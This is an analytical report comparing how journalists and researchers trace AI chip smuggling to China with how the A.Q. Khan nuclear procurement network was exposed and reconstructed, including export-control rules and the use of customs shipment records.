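# Tracing smuggled AI chips and tracing nuclear procurement networks: the investigative methods compared

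## Two controlled trades and the people who investigate them

Governments restrict exports of uranium enrichment equipment and advanced AI chips because of what buyers might do with them. Supplier states have jointly controlled the enrichment equipment since the 1970s, and the United States has restricted the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. Some buyers have tried to evade these controls. The best-known nuclear case is the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose suppliers equipped Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold to other states. The chip cases mostly concern Nvidia processors that allegedly reached China through companies in Southeast Asia. Journalists and private research groups cannot search warehouses or compel witnesses, but they have reconstructed much of the smuggling in both trades from company documents, trade data and interviews.

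### The goods

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Operators feed a uranium gas into a thin-walled tube, the rotor, which spins at high speed in a vacuum. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links thousands of them in chains. The same plant can produce reactor fuel or, if its operators enrich the uranium further, bomb material.

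Few countries can make everything such a plant needs. The rotors require unusually strong metal alloys or carbon fibre. The plant also needs bearings, magnets, vacuum pumps, valves and pressure gauges that survive a corrosive gas, and frequency converters, which supply the motors with high-frequency current. Most of these are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses and may need an export licence. Because ordinary factories also buy vacuum pumps, an investigator learns little from a single order for pumps, and a good deal more from orders for pumps, alloy and converters that lead back to one address.

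An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the chips in the smuggling cases are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), whose main data-centre models are the A100, H100, H200 and the newer B200. Large buyers usually order them already installed in servers. Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell typically mount eight in each server, a heavy metal box that also holds ordinary processors, memory, network connections and cooling. Unlike a crate of centrifuge parts, a server is a finished product that its owner can use in any building with enough electricity and cooling.

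In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts the manufacturer's price of diverted H100s at about $25,000 each and grey-market prices at roughly one and a half to two times that. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $400,000 for each eight-chip server.

Since the models differ so much in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI converts by counting 8-bit operations per second. Its figures imply that an A100 is worth about a third of an H100 and a B200 about two and a half. Two estimates of the same number of chips can therefore differ widely in computing power, depending on the mix of models assumed.

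### How export controls work

An export-control system starts with a list of goods, defined by technical thresholds. A second list names buyers. In the US this is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a licence. A seller whose goods or customer appear on a list applies for a licence, and the licensing officer asks who the end user is, meaning who will finally possess and operate the goods. The buyer usually signs a declaration naming the end user and promising not to pass the goods on. US rules also bind a seller who has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which includes being aware of a high probability of one, so wilful blindness is no defence.

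The weak point in export controls is the declaration of who will receive the goods and where. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. It often involves transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country before the final destination, which is legal and routine in itself. It may also involve a front company, which buys on behalf of a hidden customer. A front may do real business, or it may be a shell company, which does little or none. The beneficial owner of either is the person or body that ultimately owns or controls it. Smuggling, in the narrow sense that matters for chips, is physically moving controlled goods into a country in breach of export law.

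Shipments usually leave records, whether or not they are legal. A shipment record is a customs or freight entry that lists one consignment's sender, receiver, description, value and date. Most include an HS code, an international customs number that classifies the goods. Customs services devised these codes for tariffs and statistics, so a controlled server and an uncontrolled one can share a code.

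### The chip rules from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, issued its first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. The rule created new control-list entries for advanced chips and for computers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). It covered exports to China and a few other highly controlled countries.

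BIS tightened the controls a year later, in a rule issued in October 2023 and in force from 17 November. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule changed the thresholds and required notification for some chips just below them. The rule also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they take delivery. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still covers their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Whether a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence may therefore depend on who owns the company that owns the servers, which is one reason investigators spend so much time on company registers.

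Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with these limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on them as well. The administration reversed itself three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then demand had shifted to smugglers, who brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, according to the *Financial Times*. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so the American reversal did not restore the old trade.

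From December 2025 the US government allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to China under licence. One condition caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that it grants case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

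Washington has approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than have arrived there. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) took its headline figure from licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips, which the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026. Eight days earlier, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. That is one analyst's estimate, and it covers only one chip model. Still, the approved total is not a count of chips delivered, because a licence only permits a sale.

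The latest change is a BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force from 19 November. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also restricts chip rental and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that no one ever enforced.

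In early December 2026, the most advanced chips remain barred from China, and the H200 may go there if both governments agree. Congress may narrow that permission. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has backed tighter chip limits for the year-end defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Because of these reversals, a photograph of an Nvidia server in Shenzhen may not prove smuggling. An H20 may have entered lawfully, and since December 2025 an H200 may have too. Whether a server was exported illegally depends on its chip model and the date it crossed the border.

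### Where the two bodies of law differ

Many governments coordinate their controls on nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 member governments, including China since 2004. They agree on two lists, one of items made specially for nuclear use and one, dating from 1992, of dual-use goods, and each member writes both into its own law. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to keep export controls on materials related to weapons of mass destruction. Enforcement varies a great deal, but a dealer who diverts centrifuge parts today is likely to break the laws of several countries along the route.

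The limits on AI chips rest mainly on the law of one country, the United States. BIS applies that law to re-exports between foreign countries and can punish a foreign firm by cutting off its supplies, but a foreign prosecutor needs an offence under their own country's law. In Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed, a cloud company that denies smuggling chips, the suspected offence is a false statement to Singapore's authorities. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the Singapore government had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward. Malaysia was checking whether re-exports had complied with Malaysian law.

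The difference is starker inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes. The offence is getting the chips out of the lawful supply chain and across the border. A dealer in Shenzhen can therefore advertise them and talk to a foreign reporter without confessing to a crime under Chinese law.

Renting was the other large gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A Chinese company could therefore generally use restricted chips in a foreign data centre if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

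The November 2026 rule narrows this but does not end it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Operators must combine the totals for data centres that work as a linked whole. Smaller rentals remain lawful, as does computing for commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops.

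Data centres that already served Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the status of past rentals may be disputed. Smuggling estimates such as Epoch AI's exclude rented chips. Rented chips are also harder to trace, because the customer in China receives only the results of a calculation and there is no shipment for customs to record.

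### Buying for a state, selling to others

A procurement network that buys for its own state leaves different traces from one that sells to others. In the 1970s, Khan's suppliers bought for Pakistan. The buyer had one project and fairly predictable needs, so an analyst who knew how centrifuges work could infer the project's progress from the purchases. When members of the network began selling to other governments, they had to find customers and negotiate prices. They also had partners who might talk, and the network could be discovered through any customer's programme.

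The chip trade resembles the second kind more than the first, though the customers are mostly companies. Brokers buy abroad and resell inside China to whoever pays. Epoch AI assumes that intermediaries handle most smuggled chips, with a central estimate of 82 per cent, and points out that these sellers are partly visible because they want clients. A Chinese firm that arranges its own imports through a shell company does not need to advertise, so reporters are likely to miss more of that traffic.

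### The investigators

On the nuclear side, the Institute for Science and International Security, which the physicist David Albright founded in Washington in 1993, combines technical knowledge of centrifuges with satellite images and procurement documents. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which the law professor Gary Milhollin founded in 1986, tracks the companies behind weapons programmes and publishes its findings for export officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Ted Turner and Sam Nunn set up in 2001 and which operates much like a foundation, has supported work on detecting illicit nuclear trade in public data. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that mines trade and corporate records, has worked on both nuclear goods and chips.

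The groups that study chip smuggling are mostly younger or newer to the subject. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy, published an early estimate of how many chips were smuggled in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on how governments could enforce the controls. Epoch AI has published the widest recent estimate, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled through 2025. Much of the raw evidence comes from journalists, chiefly at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times*, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters. CNAS counted six outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling by June 2025.

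Outsiders matter partly because there are few official enforcers. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. But outsiders can also accuse the wrong people. In both trades, guilty cases are probably a small share of all those examined. A new company with a small office and a very large first order could be a front, but many honest start-ups also match that description. Most of the chip allegations have yet to be proved in court.

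Investigators of both trades try to establish what left the maker, who bought it, where it went, and how much there was in total. The total is easier for nuclear analysts to estimate, because a centrifuge plant of a given size needs a roughly known quantity of rotors, pumps and converters, which they can compare with the purchases they know about. Chip investigators have no such benchmark, because a company with 800 chips can usually find a use for 8,000.

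## How the Khan network was exposed and reconstructed

A.Q. Khan's purchases for Pakistan became public in 1979, about four years after they began. His sales to other countries started in 1987, but few people outside government knew their scale until Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Reporters did much of the work of exposing the purchases, while American and British intelligence agencies did most of it for the sales. Researchers and reporters worked out in detail how the business had run only afterwards.

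### Buying for Pakistan

Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, in May 1972. FDO was developing centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Khan once had 16 days of unsupervised access to two advanced German designs while he translated them at Urenco's plant in Almelo, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank. He also learned which companies made each part. Khan's buyers later took the drawings to the homes of businessmen from those companies and offered well above the price they quoted, according to the BBC correspondent Corera (2006) in *Shopping for Bombs*.

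The buying began in August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands. A physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for frequency converters. Khan left for Pakistan that December and never returned to his job.

Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan at FDO, saw sensitive material at Khan's home and reported it, and later lost his job. According to the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), Veerman refused orders to burn letters and keep quiet. Neighbours told the Dutch intelligence service that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often stopped at Khan's house, Time reported in *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister at the time, said in an interview decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go and follow him instead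 (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Carnegie's chronology lists two occasions when American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

Pakistan's purchases exposed the project. In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan high-frequency electronic equipment of the kind that enrichment plants use, and a Labour MP asked British officials whether they knew what Pakistan was buying. In 1979 the German television channel ZDF identified Khan as the man who had sought nuclear secrets at Urenco. In a declassified transcript in the National Security Archive, apparently of a broadcast on the affair, the speaker names Khan, FDO and the Pakistani brigadier responsible for the project. In 1980 the BBC's *Project 706* examined the role of British, German, Italian and Swiss companies.

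ZDF's report forced the Dutch government to open a criminal investigation. Prosecutors could not prove that Khan had stolen designs, but in 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for writing two letters seeking classified information. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons.

A secret official report of July 1979 had gone further than the prosecutors, concluding that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, possibly including drawings for its newest machine, the 4-M. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained the leaked report 25 years later. In January 2005 the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* drew a similar conclusion from the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya, according to the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel (2005). Previous accounts had assumed that Khan took only older designs.

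In early 1986, Swiss customs seized three autoclaves, heated pressure vessels for handling uranium compounds, along with the blueprints for making them. The press report *Bonn Checks Report of Smuggling of Atomic Technology to Pakistan* linked the blueprints to Leybold-Heraeus, a German vacuum-equipment maker. An executive at Urenco's German branch said that Leybold had obtained the blueprints legally while bidding for a contract. By then, newspapers had reported Khan's name, his purpose and several of his suppliers.

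### From buyer to seller

Iran was the first major customer. Corera reports that Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Several European businessmen attended, but Khan did not, and he received less than a quarter of the money. The Iranians struggled to build machines from the drawings and came back around 1993 for centrifuges and parts.

Much of what outsiders know about that second deal comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had once sold air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. Tahir told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports that the Iranian buyer paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. The centrifuges were P1s, Pakistan's first model,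 with aluminium rotors. Pakistan was replacing them with the P2, whose steel rotor spins faster and enriches more. Five hundred P1s could make only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, so they were probably most useful to Iran as working examples to copy.

Iraq received an offer too, in October 1990, when an intermediary told its intelligence service that Khan would supply a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample, which they later told inspectors never came. In 1995 UN inspectors found a memo about the offer on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer when journalists asked about it in the late 1990s. Outsiders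 therefore had a document describing Khan as a seller well before the network collapsed, but no evidence of a delivery.

The North Korean trade is the least documented. Corera describes it as a barter of centrifuge technology for the Nodong missile, which Khan wanted because a rival Pakistani agency was developing its own missile with China.

Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant. Starting in 1997 it bought 20 assembled P1s and parts for 200 more, and then ordered 10,000 P2s. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the plant would have had a capacity of about 50,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 SWU, so the plant could have produced about 250 kilograms a year, enough for more than ten weapons.

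A P2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The network chose to make them outside Pakistan and divided the work among small factories. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, an earlier study by Albright and Hinderstein, describes how Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies. A South African company, Tradefin, built the pipework that moves uranium gas in and out of the machines. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian machine shop, made stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of the components that Libya was due to receive. Most shipments passed through Dubai with false end-use declarations. Many of the manufacturers did not know what they were making.

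### Who found the sales

Two former American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the CIA received reports in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran (*A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, 2005). Analysts did not see how far the trade had gone. Robert Einhorn, then a senior State Department official, recalled that they knew Khan travelled a great deal but assumed he was importing. In January 1999, after evidence emerged of a deal with North Korea, the deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, asked Pakistan's prime minister to stop the trade. The prime minister replied that the cooperation was conventional.

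Moving production out of Pakistan made the network easier to watch. Khan's laboratory there was hard to spy on, but the network had to send orders to Dubai and Malaysia by phone and email. George Tenet, then CIA director, later said of Khan that the agency had been "inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms".

Iran's programme came to light differently, when an Iranian opposition group announced in 2002 that the country had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited it in February 2003. One of them, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s, and Corera writes that Edwards recognised the machines down to the millimetre. Albright and Hinderstein give a slightly different account, in which the design was plainly Dutch in origin but had distinctive modifications. Pakistani changes to a Dutch design would have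 been even better evidence of the source than an exact copy, since they would point to Pakistan as the intermediate owner.

In August 2003 British intelligence learned that a shipment from the Malaysian factory was about to leave for Libya. American satellites followed the German-owned freighter BBC China, and in October the authorities diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The ship then continued to Libya with other parts from Turkey that they had missed.

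Libya had already been discussing its weapons with Britain and the US since March. It renounced them on 19 December 2003 and let foreign teams remove the equipment. Libyan officials also handed over warhead plans in two plastic shopping bags. American officials confronted Pakistan with this evidence. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him immediately.

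### Watching the network or stopping it

The agencies had been following Khan's Libyan business for more than three years by the time of the seizure. The table compares their conclusions, as a British government commission and the Los Angeles Times described them, with what the network did afterwards.

| Date | What American or British agencies had concluded | What the network then did |
|---|---|---|
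| April 2000 | Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya | Sent Libya two P2 centrifuges, September 2000 |
| September 2000 | The network was mass-producing centrifuge parts for a large project | Delivered warhead plans to Libya, late 2001 or early 2002 |
| March 2002 | The network had a base in Dubai and factories in Malaysia | Began destroying its records, summer 2002 |
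| Mid-2002 | The network was central to a Libyan weapons programme | Made its first shipment from SCOPE to Dubai, December 2002 |
| January 2003 | It would be dangerous to let Khan continue | Sent more parts from SCOPE, until August 2003 |

All four SCOPE shipments therefore left Malaysia after the agencies had identified it as a production site. John Wolf, a senior State Department official at the time, was unsure, however, whether the US or Britain knew of the warhead plans before Libya's surrender.

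Einhorn said that Washington "could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time". The argument for waiting was that an early raid would catch a few middlemen and leave the rest free to regroup. The agencies also wanted to protect their sources, and they needed evidence that would convince Pakistan, where Khan was a national hero. After the September 2001 attacks, the US depended on Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Corera adds that officials did not know how to shut down businessmen in so many countries at once. They considered sabotaging the Malaysian plants and rejected the idea.

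Wolf called the result "a textbook case of government doing things right". George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, saw no gain from waiting, because Iran had obtained centrifuges and know-how in the meantime. Waiting also led to the loss of evidence, because network members realised that someone was watching them and had more than a year to shred papers and delete emails before the seizure. From 2002 they also copied centrifuge designs onto CDs, Corera reports, and nobody knows where all the copies went.

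The South African branch weakens the case for waiting. Three years of surveillance had apparently not revealed it, and Tahir did not mention it to the Malaysian police. American investigators discovered it only after Libya's surrender, when they found a lathe and some import and export records there. But a raid in 2000 would probably have missed it too. Waiting seems easiest to defend in 2000, when the agencies knew of a deal but little about the factories. By mid-2002 they knew the customer and two of the main locations, and more equipment got through each month they waited.

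### One order from Singapore to Taranto

The Malaysian order shows what kind of evidence can connect an ordinary factory to a nuclear programme. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company. The police described the two grades as uncontrolled and accepted that the purchase had raised no suspicion at SCOPE.

Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, obtained hundreds of Bikar's internal papers in 2004 and published a few in 2010 as *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. One delivery note lists an aluminium tube 2,300 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE cut each of these tubes into two P2 casings. The police counted 2,208 casings in the cargo at Taranto, which would have taken 1,104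 tubes. Each tube weighs about 82 kilograms, so the tubes for those casings account for about 90 of the 300 tonnes.

The papers also include a June 2002 invoice to Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who supervised the work at SCOPE, that lists tubes of a stronger alloy for P1 rotors. That alloy is on international dual-use control lists. According to the institute, another company near SCOPE made the rotors. The police had stressed that the seized cargo contained no rotating parts and that SCOPE could not make such parts. Both statements may be true, but they gave an incomplete account of the network's work in Malaysia.

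The evidence from the factory comes mostly from staff. SCOPE had about 30 permanent employees and understood the order, worth around 13 million ringgit, to be for the oil and gas industry. Whenever a part was finished, Tinner collected his drawings and deleted the copies from the computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

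SCOPE's delivery papers named a trading company in Dubai as the recipient of all four shipments, and the police found no document that showed SCOPE exporting to Libya. The link to Libya came only from the seizure and Tahir's statement. The containers seized at Taranto held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, and Tahir had sent them from Dubai.

The parts were hard to identify even in hand. The police showed photographs to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, whose experts replied that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". Interpreting them required knowing that the network existed. An Nvidia server is easier to identify because its maker and model are enough.

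The same papers bear on a separate dispute over when Tinner began working for the CIA. German magazines reported in early 2005 that he had been an American informer. *Urs Tinner* (2006), on the nonproliferation blog Arms Control Wonk, cites a report in *Focus* that investigators had found reports in his files that made sense only if he had written them for an intelligence service. Some accounts date his recruitment to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. At Tinner's request, SCOPE sent Bikar drawings of defects in the tubes, and in March 2002 Bikar complained to a broker that about a fifth of the tubes were poor. The institute infers that Tinner still cared about making good centrifuges. But an informer protecting his cover might also have complained, so the papers do not settle the date.

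### Suppliers, courts and a lathe

The South African inquiry began with a specialised lathe. Shipping records showed that Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company, had sent it to Tradefin in late 2000. Tradefin was supposed to use it to make rotors but could not get the right steel, and returned the lathe in December 2001. American officials later found it in Libya. South African police raided Tradefin in September 2004 and found the pipework for 1,000 centrifuges in 11 freight containers, along with trunks of designs and photographs.

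The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the deal in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, using police statements, affidavits and factory records. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, told police that Tahir had offered him a commission over dinner in Dubai in 1999. Tahir said the piping was for a refinery. Wisser arranged for Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, to build it. Meyer admitted knowing the piping was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he had not known which country would receive it. Wisser later urged Meyer to melt everything down, but Meyer kept the plant, which his lawyer called "a work of art".

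Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges first said they thought the equipment was for water purification. In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty and named Khan, Tahir and the German engineer Gotthard Lerch as his partners, according to the US State Department cable *AQ Khan Trial*. The institute then put the indictment, the plea agreement and a statement by Tahir online as *South African Documents*. These documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing, but both men's statements need some caution because Wisser was bargaining over his sentence and Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge, as the campaign group Judicial Watch noted in *Malaysian Mystery*.

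The plea also limited the evidence available to researchers. The Mail & Guardian reported that the trial might have lasted three years and aired sensitive evidence about the network, but the agreement made most of that unnecessary. An earlier Mail & Guardian (2006) article on the charge sheet reported prosecutors' allegation that Wisser's company had also supplied enrichment equipment to India, Pakistan's main enemy.

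Lerch's first trial in Germany collapsed in 2006. BASIC, a think tank, reported in *You rang, Dr Khan?* that the judges had thrown out Tahir's testimony, while DW, in *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*, attributed the collapse to documents the government had withheld. According to the Arms Control Association, the government could not establish in later proceedings that Lerch had knowingly worked on Libya's weapons programme. Prosecutors found it difficult to prove what a supplier knew, even after governments had seized the parts and Libya had admitted what they were for.

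Reporters could ask suppliers about motive. Steve Coll of the *New Yorker* interviewed Geiges and Peter Griffin, a British businessman, as Perkovich (2006) recounts in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*. Geiges said he was three years from retirement and feared losing his job if he went to the authorities. Griffin argued that the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb. Malaysian police, relying on Tahir, alleged that Griffin had drawn up the layout of a centrifuge workshop for Libya. Griffin denied any knowing involvement in a Libyan nuclear programme, and no one had charged him when Dawn published *Briton accused of helping Libya build N-bomb*. Griffin's interview shows how he justified supplying Pakistan, but it does not resolve the Libyan allegation.

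### How much outsiders found for themselves

Reporters did much to expose Khan's buying. They named him while Pakistan was still building its plant, and one broadcast led to a prosecution that Dutch officials had avoided for years. Officials helped the reporters, who could also follow a visible trail of orders placed with European companies.

Journalists and private researchers have a weaker record on the network's sales. Before October 2003 none of them had publicly traced the Malaysian or South African factories. Corera says he took up the subject because Libya's announcement mystified him. The source list for Albright's chapter on Libya, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010), consists mostly of Tahir's statement, IAEA reports, the Malaysian police report and the Bikar papers, nearly all of which Albright's group obtained after the seizure. An outsider visiting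 SCOPE in 2002 would have seen a small machine shop that exported aluminium parts to a trading company in Dubai.

Outsiders also uncovered facts that governments had not released. The Bikar papers corrected the official Malaysian account, and German reporters uncovered an informer whom the CIA had good reason to hide. Researchers also passed information between countries, because investigators in one country often learned things about another country's citizens that its prosecutors did not know. In 2006 Albright told Congress that the US government had ignored Swiss prosecutors' requests for more than a year, and that he had helped them write to a senior American official (Albright, in *Prepared Statement of Mr. David Albright*). In 2007 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, collected the scattered findings in a dossier called *Nuclear Black Markets*.

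Government inspectors could examine centrifuges, take inventories and compare what a state declared with what it had, which no private group could do. The IAEA also helped South Africa establish what Wisser's company had really been making.

### Whether Khan acted alone

Khan said in his confession that he had acted independently of every Pakistani government. Many experts doubted this, since it spared Pakistan much embarrassment. Pakistan's defenders point instead to the foreign businessmen in the network. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2005) read Albright and Hinderstein's first study as support for the view that the network was a gang of international smugglers. Albright and Hinderstein had stressed how international the network was, but they had also written that it could not have grown so dangerous without the "utter corruption and dishonesty" of successive Pakistani governments.

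The dispute is partly about what Khan could do without permission. Iran received used centrifuges from Pakistan's own weapons programme, and Tahir said Khan had told him that centrifuges and uranium were flown from Pakistan to Libya. It is hard to imagine that nobody in the security services noticed. However, Khan had run his laboratory for years with an unlimited budget and almost no oversight, so officials may not have asked questions. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who is no relation, said that American warnings had been too vague to act on.

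Corera thinks Khan was, on the whole, a lone actor, but he treats each deal separately. Pakistani officials probably had a good idea of the barter with North Korea, which brought Pakistan missiles. The Libyan sale looks much more like private business, and the first Iranian deal may have owed as much to the European suppliers as to Khan. Corera's reading seems the most reasonable, although the evidence about North Korea is thin. Tahir told the police that the network was loose, with no rigid hierarchy or head, a description that suited both him and Khan.

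### What remains unaccounted for

Albright estimated in 2006 that about 50 people had been actively involved in the Khan network, and investigators thought they had not identified all the important ones. In later testimony in *Nuclear Black Markets*, Albright cited a South African official's estimate that the network had operated in 30 to 40 countries, few of which had prosecuted anyone.

Libya is the only customer whose purchases investigators understand fairly well, but in September 2008 the IAEA reported that Libya had not given a full picture of its past procurement. According to *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* (Crail, 2008), the omissions mattered only for the timeline of Libya's contacts with the network and other suppliers. Iran denied receiving a weapon design, but inspectors there found papers that resembled the Libyan set. Intelligence agencies also overheard the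 network's businessmen discussing another customer, whom the agencies had not identified when Corera spoke in 2006.

Khan died in October 2021, and Pakistan is not known to have ever let foreign investigators question him in person. It also refused to tell them which goods it had bought through the same suppliers. Without that information, investigators cannot subtract Pakistan's purchases from the workshops' output to see how much may have gone to someone else.

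## Customs and shipping records

Some countries release shipment records, and commercial data services collect them and sell access. Researchers have used the records to find companies that supply nuclear and missile programmes and, more recently, to find restricted AI chips on their way to China.

### What a record contains

The fields in shipping records vary by country. US customs releases 22 fields for cargo arriving in the country by sea, according to *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They include the names and addresses of the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and the "notify party", whom the carrier contacts on arrival. Others give the ship, the ports, the container number, the weight, the number of packages and a description of the cargo. The consignee may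 be a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, so its name does not always lead to the end user.

The American list includes neither the value of the goods nor an HS code. But Bellingcat's *ImportYeti*, a guide to a free search site for US sea imports since 2015, mentions HS codes among the fields. A data company may have inferred some of those codes from the description of the goods, so an analyst should not assume that the importer declared them. Other countries' records often give both a value and a code.

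The description is free text, typed by or for the exporter. One sample record on ImportGenius' *University Of Wisconsin* page, for a shipment that arrived in July 2025, begins "LABOROTORY EQUIPMENT", so anyone searching for the correct spelling would miss it.

For all their faults, shipment records contain something that national trade statistics lack. Statistics give the total trade in a product between two countries, whereas shipment records link each consignment to particular companies, as OEC's *Bill of Lading* page explains. (A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for a cargo, and analysts often call this kind of data "bill-of-lading-level".)

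### Which countries' records outsiders can read

The Wisconsin Project's *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* (Godsey and Lincy, 2017) compared four of the main data services. It found that most of the countries for which they offered company-level records were in Latin America, and the rest were the US, India, Russia and a few others. None of the four listed Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. Two listed China, but a record of a shipment from China to Iran would name the Chinese exporter and identify the recipient only by country.

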